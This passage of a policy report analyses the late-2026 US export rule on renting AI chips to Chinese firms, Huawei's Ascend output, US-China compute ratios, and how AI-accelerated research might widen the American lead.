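BIS will consider applications for these licences case by case. This standard is formally more generous than the presumption of denial that applies to a Chinese company buying a Blackwell chip, but officials could still refuse nearly every application. Or they could use approvals as leverage in talks with Beijing, and a few large licences could undo much of the rule's effect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and firm enforcement, and says a middle path is more likely than either.

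Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people are shown, need no licence. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption helps online retailers and social media companies, but it makes inspectors' work harder because many of the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. An operator would need to monitor what its customers run, which they usually want kept private.

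Data centres that already gave Chinese companies more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS threatens the operator's future purchases because its power over a chip is clearest when somebody ships it or hands it over, and less clear when the chip stays in the same rack with the same customer. The threat should worry any company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but an operator willing to run its present chips until they wear out has less to lose.

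### Five more countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips to its Malaysian data centre without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover renting, so the American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

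The rule also makes it harder for designers in countries subject to the licence requirements to order AI chips from foreign factories. Factories must already presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips, and these designers now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after promising to. This ended the requirement for licences to export the parameters of the most capable closed models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on chips made abroad with American technology, and an exception that lets manufacturers move chips between countries while making them. It also restored the older licence requirements for the countries on the 2023 list. In practice, the five new countries now join that list.

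### What remains open

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. A chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so export rules do not apply to it. This gap is made less serious by the fact that American officials can inspect a building in Virginia and go to court if its owner refuses. But a developer gets the same benefit from training a model there as it would in Malaysia.

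A Chinese company could also rent through a front company, such as a Singaporean one with no obvious Chinese owner, much as smugglers do. The operator needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in export law includes awareness that such use is very likely. But the Chinese company would have to keep up the pretence for as long as it rents, and a large contract leaves payments and network traffic for investigators to find. BIS has few people to look for this evidence, so it will depend on operators to notice suspicious customers.

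The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a firmer legal basis by letting the Commerce Department control remote access itself, even when no chip changes hands. That might allow officials to act directly against an operator that keeps serving its old Chinese customers, and it could settle doubts about how far BIS's 2009 opinion still holds. The act was still a bill in early December. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters's sources said Chinese companies feared that the Huang scandal would give the bill momentum, and Nanos and colleagues also expect more legislation.

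### The first effects

Suppliers reacted to the rule well before the February deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. Second-hand chips sold in a hurry are a diversion risk, although selling them within one of the five countries now generally requires a licence.

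SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026). To get an idea of the scale, suppose that all of it was rental at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek's engineers assumed for an H800:

$12.58 billion / ($2 × 8,760 hours × 3 years) ≈ 240,000 chips

That would be about a quarter of the million H100s that China was thought to be renting. Newer chips cost more to rent, so the true number may be smaller, and some of the delayed business may resume if BIS grants licences. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this industry, expects Chinese developers to train more at home and serve customers from abroad.

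Tencent gave the clearest company statement. On an earnings call on 18 November, Lau said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models. The next day, Alibaba said that it was still assessing the consequences but warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad.

Alibaba's accounts do not yet show whether the rule has hurt the company, because they run only to the end of September, seven weeks before the rule took effect. In the three months to September, revenue from its cloud and AI computing services rose 53 per cent and its capital spending rose 60 per cent.

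The reports of a late model at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and of feared delays at Moonshot are worse for Chinese AI but harder to interpret. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* blamed the developers' troubles on both the new rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation.

### Objections in China and elsewhere

Beijing called the rule "economic coercion", despite its own refusal to let most of the licensed H200s into the country. The two positions make more sense together if Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to have the home market and Chinese developers to use Nvidia's chips abroad, which renting allowed. Lau, who expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, said the domestic industry was improving very fast.

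Malaysia and its neighbours have reason to object even if their companies did nothing wrong. They lose Chinese tenants, their operators need licences that American-owned competitors do not, and investors cannot be sure that new data centres will get chips. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. BIS had rejected the AI Diffusion Rule partly because the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status. The agency has now given five countries a similar status, though on more specific grounds.

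Data centre operators may worry most about BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 may have relied on the 2009 opinion, and could face penalties if BIS now persuades a court that the chips already needed a licence. The law firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the method of counting linked data centres. They have until 19 January 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterwards.

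### How large the effect should be

The formula for the lag gives an idea of what to expect. If a follower loses a share *s* of its compute and nothing else changes, its lag grows by

extra lag, in years = −ln(1 − s) / ln g

The table uses two values of *g*, the yearly growth in effective compute. The first is the 16 used in earlier examples and the second is 7, the lowest of the earlier estimates.

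| Share of compute lost | Extra lag if g = 16 | Extra lag if g = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0.8 months | 1.1 months |
| One third | 1.8 months | 2.5 months |
| One half | 3 months | 4.3 months |
| Three quarters | 6 months | 8.5 months |

If renting would have supplied a third of China's compute by the end of 2027, losing all of it would lengthen the lag by about two months, from 6–8 months to 8–10. This is an upper estimate of the effect of the rule alone, because BIS may license some rentals and companies will replace others.

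Sullivan's higher estimate of China's compute includes smuggled as well as rented chips, so it allows for a larger effect. If China lost access to all of these chips, the compute ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 7 and the lag would lengthen by about four and a half months, but the rule on renting doesn't affect chips already smuggled in.

Individual developers could suffer much more than the country as a whole. A company that rented half its compute would fall three months further behind, while one that trained entirely on its own chips in China would lose nothing and might even gain if engineers left its competitors to join it.

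### Whether the rule has already slowed Chinese AI

The rule is unlikely to explain why some models were late in November, because developers need months to train a large model and prepare it for release, and existing rentals could continue until February. If Zhipu was already behind schedule about a week after the rule took effect, most of the delay must have begun earlier. Operators may have turned Chinese customers away before the rule took effect, because reports of it had circulated since August. But the Reuters report describes customers trying to rent more chips, which could have temporarily increased their compute.

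Distillation is an even bigger complication. In the earlier example, losing the benefit of copied answers could add about three months to the lag, more than losing every rented chip would add for China as a whole. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China in the same week that BIS published the rule. A slowdown in 2027 could come from any of these changes, and its start date will not be enough to tell which one caused it.

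Company statements are only weak evidence of the rule's effect. Managers who have missed a deadline can shift some of the blame to Washington, and Chinese companies want the rule withdrawn. But Lau admitted a problem to investors, whom he had good reason to reassure, so his statement is decent evidence that Tencent rented chips it needed. His comments about Tencent's models are a forecast, though, and no one can yet compare them with what Tencent releases.

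Models that developers begin training after 17 February 2027 will provide a fairer test. A run the size of K3's might take 90 days, followed by further training and testing, so the first of these models should appear around summer 2027. One late or disappointing model would prove little, because the measured lag varies for many reasons. Detecting a two-month change will require results from several releases, preferably on private tests that the developers could not prepare for.

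Comparing developers would be more informative than looking at their average. If the loss of rented chips matters, the developers that rented most should fall further behind than those with plenty of chips at home, and their models should weaken in every area, mathematics as much as programming. If the loss of copied answers matters more, models should weaken most in programming and long agent tasks, where copying probably helped most, whether or not their developers rented chips abroad.

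Researchers will also have to distinguish less frequent releases from weaker models. Moonshot released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro 99 days later. A developer that goes from releasing a model every three months to every six will be about a month and a half further behind on average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on its release day as the last. If the Chinese lag is still six to eight months at the end of 2027, BIS licensed much of the renting, developers found other chips, or the lost compute mattered less than the formula predicts.

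## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's own supply

In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies acted simultaneously against chip smuggling, chip rentals and the copying of AI models' answers. Parekh argues that this put Huawei at the centre of China's AI effort. Many critics of the controls would blame Washington for that outcome.

Before the controls, Chinese AI developers had little reason to buy Chinese chips, because Nvidia's were faster and had better software. Huawei therefore lacked the sales to fund new designs and the users to find faults. The controls cut off Nvidia's chips and so gave Huawei those customers. Critics argue that Chinese companies will, with practice, make enough good chips for China to do without American ones. The controls would then stop working, and the United States would have extended its lead for a time but helped create a self-sufficient rival.

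This assumes that customers were the main thing Chinese chipmakers lacked, and that Beijing could not have provided them itself. Timing also matters, because a rival that becomes self-sufficient in 2040 harms the United States much less than one that does so in 2030.

### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

Something similar happened with supercomputers. China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest, ran on Intel processors. Its owners planned to double its size in 2015 by adding more Intel processors, according to TOP500, which ranks supercomputers. But in August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied for one and the department refused.

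In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers at 93 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). It ran on 40,960 Chinese SW26010 processors, each about as fast as the Xeon Phi chips that Intel could no longer send. TOP500 wrote that the American ban had led to "a more concerted effort" in China to make such chips.

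The ban can't have started the SW26010, though. The laboratory behind it had developed the chip over the five years since its previous machine, and TaihuLight debuted only 14 months after Intel's statement. The ban may have persuaded officials to spend more on later chips.

The TaihuLight precedent shows that Chinese engineers can design a competitive processor, and that refusing to sell China chips does not stop a determined government from building one supercomputer. It is weaker evidence about AI, where developers need millions of chips. TaihuLight used 40,960 processors, less than 3 per cent of the number of Ascend chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026, and the government could accept a high price for each one. The controls were also narrower in 2015, when Washington withheld only finished processors. It now also withholds many of the machines and parts needed to make them.

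### What limits Chinese production

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, increasingly makes the processors in them. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength. This is slow, and each pass can introduce errors.

Epoch AI reports in a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch thinks Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are unlikely before the 2030s, and expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density until then.

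SMIC also loses many chips to defects. If defects are scattered evenly, the share of chips that work, called the yield, falls exponentially with the chip's area:

yield = e^(−D × area)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre. SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone processors work, which have an area of 137 square millimetres. D is then about 0.0026, and only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre processors would work. At 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two pieces of silicon in Huawei's 910C, the yield would be 18 per cent. At 400 it would be 35 per cent. The newer Ascend 950 uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, probably for this reason.

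For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. China's main producer, CXMT, was making very little of it at the start of 2026. Huawei has relied largely on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it began. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

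Even the processors were often made abroad. Epoch reports that a teardown of the 910C found silicon from TSMC, and that Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's wafers in 2024 through an intermediary. Huawei's recent output is therefore a poor measure of what China can make unaided. The table gives Epoch's central estimates for 2026. The last column is this report's conversion into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total calculating speed.

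| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than 40 per cent of the total depends on foreign memory that the US government has tried to cut off. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, and bases it partly on unexplained jumps in two memory distributors' sales.

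### Controls on memory and tools

The memory controls of December 2024 apply to memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, a limit that all HBM then in production exceeded. The same rule added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controlled list.

These measures are the supporters' best answer to the objection about customers. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can't meet that demand without memory and good factories, which these measures make harder to get.

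Smuggled memory could weaken the rule but probably not defeat it. Epoch considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

The tool controls have bigger gaps, because several of the most important toolmakers are Dutch or Japanese. The MATCH Act, introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, is an attempt to close them. A committee approved it 20 days later, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would ban sales anywhere in China of immersion DUV machines, the most precise kind SMIC can still buy. It would also put five Chinese chip companies under restrictions by law, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before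 Washington extended its own rules to their companies, Tom's Hardware reports. The companies include SMIC and CXMT, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

Servicing may matter as much as sales, because these machines need spare parts and regular maintenance. Negotiators softened this part of the bill, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Faisal also reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

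The Dutch government says it should decide what Dutch companies export. ASML, which expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China, also argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. This is the objection about customers, applied one step further back in the supply chain. ASML has an obvious interest in making it, but is probably right about the direction of the effect, because a Chinese toolmaker is more likely to find buyers if ASML can't sell to them.

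SMIC would lose access to new machines within months, and replacing them with Chinese machines of the same quality could take years. Chinese factories could use the 150 days to stock up on machines and spare parts, as they did with memory in 2024.

### Ascend against Nvidia

Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. The difference in compute is much larger because Nvidia's chips are faster. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950.

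| Year | Ascend chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | Share using only Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5.3% | No estimate |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Just under 4%, at most 6% | About 0.5% |
| 2027 | No estimate | No estimate | 2.2% | About 1% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the shares of 5.3 and 2.2 per cent, and the other figures come from Epoch. Both sources imply that Huawei is falling further behind in total compute even as it makes more chips.

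The last column understates China's own supply because it leaves out the 950PR, which uses no HBM. With that chip included, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100 equivalents with Chinese memory in 2026, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

In arguing for the controls, the Council on Foreign Relations makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, this is true only of chips with Chinese HBM. A hundred times Huawei's whole output in 2026 would be 88 million H100 equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia made that year.

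Epoch splits the gap for chips with Chinese HBM into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

CXMT's expansion shrinks the first factor quickly, but the second grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. The memory controls therefore matter most now, and the controls on lithography machines will matter more towards 2030.

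Huawei hopes to get round the lithography limit by stacking layers of processor circuits on top of each other. China can still import most of the tools for this. But a stack works only if every layer does, so at the defect rate assumed above, about half of two-layer phone processors would work and only about 1 per cent of two-layer stacks of 800 square millimetres. Huawei plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Its schedule could change, since it presented a faster version of its plans in September, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

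### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will link 8,192 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks. On paper, the linked Ascends are about as fast as 4,100 H100s. Distant chips have to share connections, so the real speed depends heavily on how engineers arrange the work.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much computing power the company can assemble in one place. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use, and then calculated how many Ascends that power would run. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older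 chips were operating there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is very uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. That is roughly 3 to 12 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a central estimate of 7 per cent. At least two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is a little over two years behind the record. It may fall further behind, because the record has been doubling every seven months, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100 equivalents there in early 2028, less than twice the present figure.

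Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, more than two and a half times as much as a GB300 uses for the same computing power. The extra power raises costs, but China has plenty of electricity, so it need not limit how much Huawei builds.

In principle, the site is more than big enough to train a good model. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia chips, 81,000 H100 equivalents could finish Kimi K3's main training run in about eight days. It is less clear whether Chinese developers can get close to that efficiency from Ascends.

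### Running models and training them

Ascend chips are much better established for running models than for training them. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s and said the system was already handling substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, half of all requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and the model then generated about 138 tokens a second for each user.

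Those are good speeds, but the conditions were favourable. The requests averaged 98,000 tokens, and the system had already processed 97.2 per cent of this text and could reuse the results, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each chip took in 929,600 tokens a second including reused text and 26,030 excluding it. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascends. Its software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not committed to Huawei alone.

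Still, this is a big change from 2025, when SemiAnalysis reported that Western chips handled most of DeepSeek's traffic. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, but Epoch reports that it went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish.

Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips have to work on one job and keep exchanging results. One faulty chip or software bug can halt or spoil the whole run. A company running a finished model can put separate copies on separate groups of chips, so a failure affects only one group. Huawei is also closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumes, they offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times the calculating speed per dollar.

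Some Chinese companies say they have overcome the problems with training. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can train a large model, but that would not show that they can do so efficiently. Epoch finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

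Ascends can help with training by serving customers, which frees Nvidia chips to train models. Suppose a developer has 100 Nvidia chips and uses 70 to serve customers and 30 for training. If Ascends take over half of the serving, the developer can move 35 Nvidia chips to training, for a total of 65. By the formula for the lag, with effective compute growing sixteenfold a year, that would shorten the lag by about three months. Investment analysts quoted in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect Chinese companies to divide the work this way.

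### What would have happened anyway

China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls of 2022. Its national plan for the industry dates from 2014, and Jin and colleagues note that its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 made technological self-reliance a priority. Huawei released the first version of CANN, its software for programming Ascends, in 2018. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, and 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) describes this as the moment when many Chinese technology companies realised that they could suddenly lose a foreign supplier.

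But the market shares that Chan gave Congress show that few AI developers acted on that lesson before 2023. The critics are right that the controls led buyers to switch after years of official encouragement had failed.

Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market can rise without their making more chips, however, because it also rises when Nvidia sells less in China. Huawei's sales did grow, but the growth relied heavily on foreign silicon and memory. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, another customer does not add to its output. The extra demand may let it charge more and invest more, but that would increase production only later.

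The critics have a better case on software, which needs no lithography machines. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe how Huawei supplies DeepSeek with chips it can't get elsewhere, and in return DeepSeek's engineers make those chips useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Other companies can now use the resulting software, and Washington can't undo that by allowing Nvidia chip sales again.

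Lifting the controls would not necessarily take customers away from Huawei, because Beijing also limits imports of Nvidia's chips. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers customers several years earlier than Beijing could have done alone, but the limits on chipmaking tools and memory kept them from taking full advantage of the opportunity.

### When Chinese output could catch up

Some arithmetic shows how much the growth rates matter. Epoch estimates that in 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100 equivalents with Chinese HBM, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's output then grows by a factor H each year and Nvidia's by a factor N, the time until Huawei reaches a given share is

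years after 2028 = ln(share / 1%) / ln(H / N)

Epoch's estimates imply that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028, which gives N = 2. Tripling each year is about the pace Epoch expects for Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM over the same period. Quadrupling each year matches Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. The table gives the first year in which Huawei would reach each share.

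| Huawei's yearly growth | 10% of Nvidia's output | 50% | Equal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2034 | 2038 | 2040 |
| Fourfold | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 |

Neither pace could last that long. Quadrupling every year until 2035 would multiply Huawei's output by more than 16,000. The later dates are therefore better read as the earliest possible, unless Nvidia slows down. If Nvidia's output grew by only 50% a year while Huawei's quadrupled, Huawei would catch up in 2033. Counting chips without HBM would make the dates a year or two earlier.

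China could replace its American chips long before it matched Nvidia. At the faster pace, Huawei would make 16 million H100 equivalents in 2030 alone, almost twice the total that China might have had by the end of 2027 without the rule on renting.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the American lead in 2028. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and the compute ratio were 100, the formula would give a lag of about 20 months, and at a ratio of 10 it would give 10 months. The true lag should be shorter than 20 months, because Chinese companies will still have many American chips and because other Chinese makers add about a quarter to Huawei's output.

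If the customers Huawei gained from the controls raised its growth from threefold to fourfold a year, China would reach the 10 per cent mark in 2032 instead of 2034. The controls would still give the United States a longer lead, but that lead would end about two years sooner. No one has measured whether the extra customers make that much difference. The objection is weaker if they make less, and much stronger if Chinese engineers find a way round the limits on memory and lithography.

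## Proposals of 2026 to widen the lead and to use it

China is unlikely to match American chip output before the 2030s, so Washington has some years to use its advantage in compute. In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), IFP projects that the five largest American AI developers will average about ten times the compute of their Chinese counterparts at the end of the year. It expects a ratio of about eight to one for the two countries as a whole. Both figures can be right if the largest developers hold a larger share of national compute in America than in China.

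ByteDance is better supplied than the average Chinese developer. It was one of the first two companies to receive H200s, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Alibaba train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. One well-supplied company can matter more than the average. If ByteDance had half of the five Chinese developers' combined compute, an average American developer would have four times as much as ByteDance and 16 times as much as each of the other four. By the lag formula, with effective compute growing sixteenfold a year, ByteDance would be six months behind and the others a year.

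But the Chinese models that most alarmed Washington came from DeepSeek and Moonshot, both much smaller than ByteDance. If ByteDance trains abroad, its position now depends partly on which rentals BIS licenses.

### Other estimates of the compute ratio

Most national estimates are close to IFP's. The writer Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly 7 in *America and China*, a November article in Freedom Frequency. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses 9, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses 10. Anthropic cites a study's forecast of about 11 if Washington tightens its restrictions. The lag varies less than the ratio, from 8.4 months at a ratio of 7 to 10.4 months at a ratio of 11.

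Comparisons of individual companies vary more. Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, far below IFP's average of ten. He may have had a company like ByteDance in mind.

The American lead is much larger in new chip production than in the existing stock of chips. In June testimony, David Feith cited an IFP estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. The American figure is 43 to 111 times as large. The gap in total compute is smaller, mainly because Chinese companies have bought, smuggled and rented so many American chips.

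That is a good reason to concentrate on leaks, and many of the proposals do. In August, in a report on AI that automates AI research, IFP recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, fewer gaps in the chip rules, better records of chip sales, and help for companies against distillation. It also recommended security guidelines to protect model parameters from theft, and more electricity and data centres at home. Building at home raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute without relying on catching smugglers. Doubling American compute adds about three months to the lag, as does halving China's. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consultancy American Global Strategies complains that the United States, unlike China, has made little headway against its own barriers.

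Anthropic wants the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Under the formula, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of 16, and a 24-month lead requires 256. The ratio of 11 that Anthropic cites falls short of both. If Chinese developers also learned new methods half a year late, the lag would be about 13 months, just inside the range. A two-year lead would require another source of advantage.

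### AI that does AI research

Anthropic expects that advantage to come from models that help build their successors. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of such a model, and more of the experiments they propose. The copies find better methods, which produce a more capable model and let each chip do more, so the next round of research starts with more copies of a better model. The gap in effective compute can then grow even if the ratio of chips stays the same. Egan and Amodei both described versions of this feedback in 2025, when there was little evidence of how strong it was.

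Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role in it. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

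Claude in effect assessed its own work, so the exact percentage is somewhat doubtful. The percentage also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the speed directly. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, its staff concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

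The estimate depends a lot on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, but only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. In August IFP noted that Epoch's own benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly that month that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, though METR derived a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. So the feedback has probably started at one company, and its strength is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

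To see what it could do to the lead, start with a leader that has ten times the follower's effective compute. Both sides' chips grow fourfold a year. The follower's methods also improve fourfold, but the leader's improve eightfold because AI does more of its research. The leader's effective compute grows

4 × 8 = 32 times a year

and the follower's grows 16 times. The tenfold gap becomes twentyfold after one year, fortyfold after two and eightyfold after three.

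The lag in months grows much more slowly, because each month of the leader's progress now covers more ground. It starts at 10 months and reaches 10.4 after one year and about 15 after three. At this rate it would take almost seven years to reach 24 months. A stronger feedback would widen the gap faster, but the feedback argument supports a long lead in calendar time less strongly than it supports a large gap in capability.

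### When discoveries leak

The calculation assumes that the follower never learns any of the leader's extra discoveries. Suppose instead that it learns each of them *d* years late. At any moment it then lacks only the last *d* years' worth, and since the extra discoveries double the leader's efficiency once a year, the gap settles at

gap = 10 × 2^d

| Time the extra discoveries stay secret | Gap after one year | Gap after three years | Lag after three years |
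|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 20 | 80 | 15.2 months |
| One year | 20 | 20 | 10.4 months |
| Six months | 14 | 14 | 9.2 months |
| Three months | 12 | 12 | 8.6 months |

With six months of secrecy, the gap rises from 10 to 14 and then stops growing. The lag falls from 10 months to about 9 because the follower also benefits from the faster research. Feedback makes a lead larger, but by this reckoning the lead keeps growing only if the secrecy is permanent.

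Permanent secrecy would be new. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's release, although OpenAI had withheld the training details. The leading companies are now trying harder to keep their methods secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Automated research might be easier to keep secret, since fewer employees would know each result and be able to take it to a new job. It might also produce so many small improvements that a rival would gain little from learning a few of them.

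Theft is a bigger danger. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model parameters or copy secret methods overnight, and cites RAND's 2024 judgement that the leading developers were not on course to withstand a hostile state. A thief who took a model that does AI research would gain its research ability along with everything else it had been trained to do.

Someone who stole a model would still need chips to run it. In the example, even instant copying cannot bring the gap below 10. Parrack similarly argues that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. That part of the lead doesn't depend on secrets, but it does depend on keeping the chips from China.

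### Experiments, harder problems and "good enough"

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas, as human researchers do, so adding more of these systems speeds up research by less than their number suggests.

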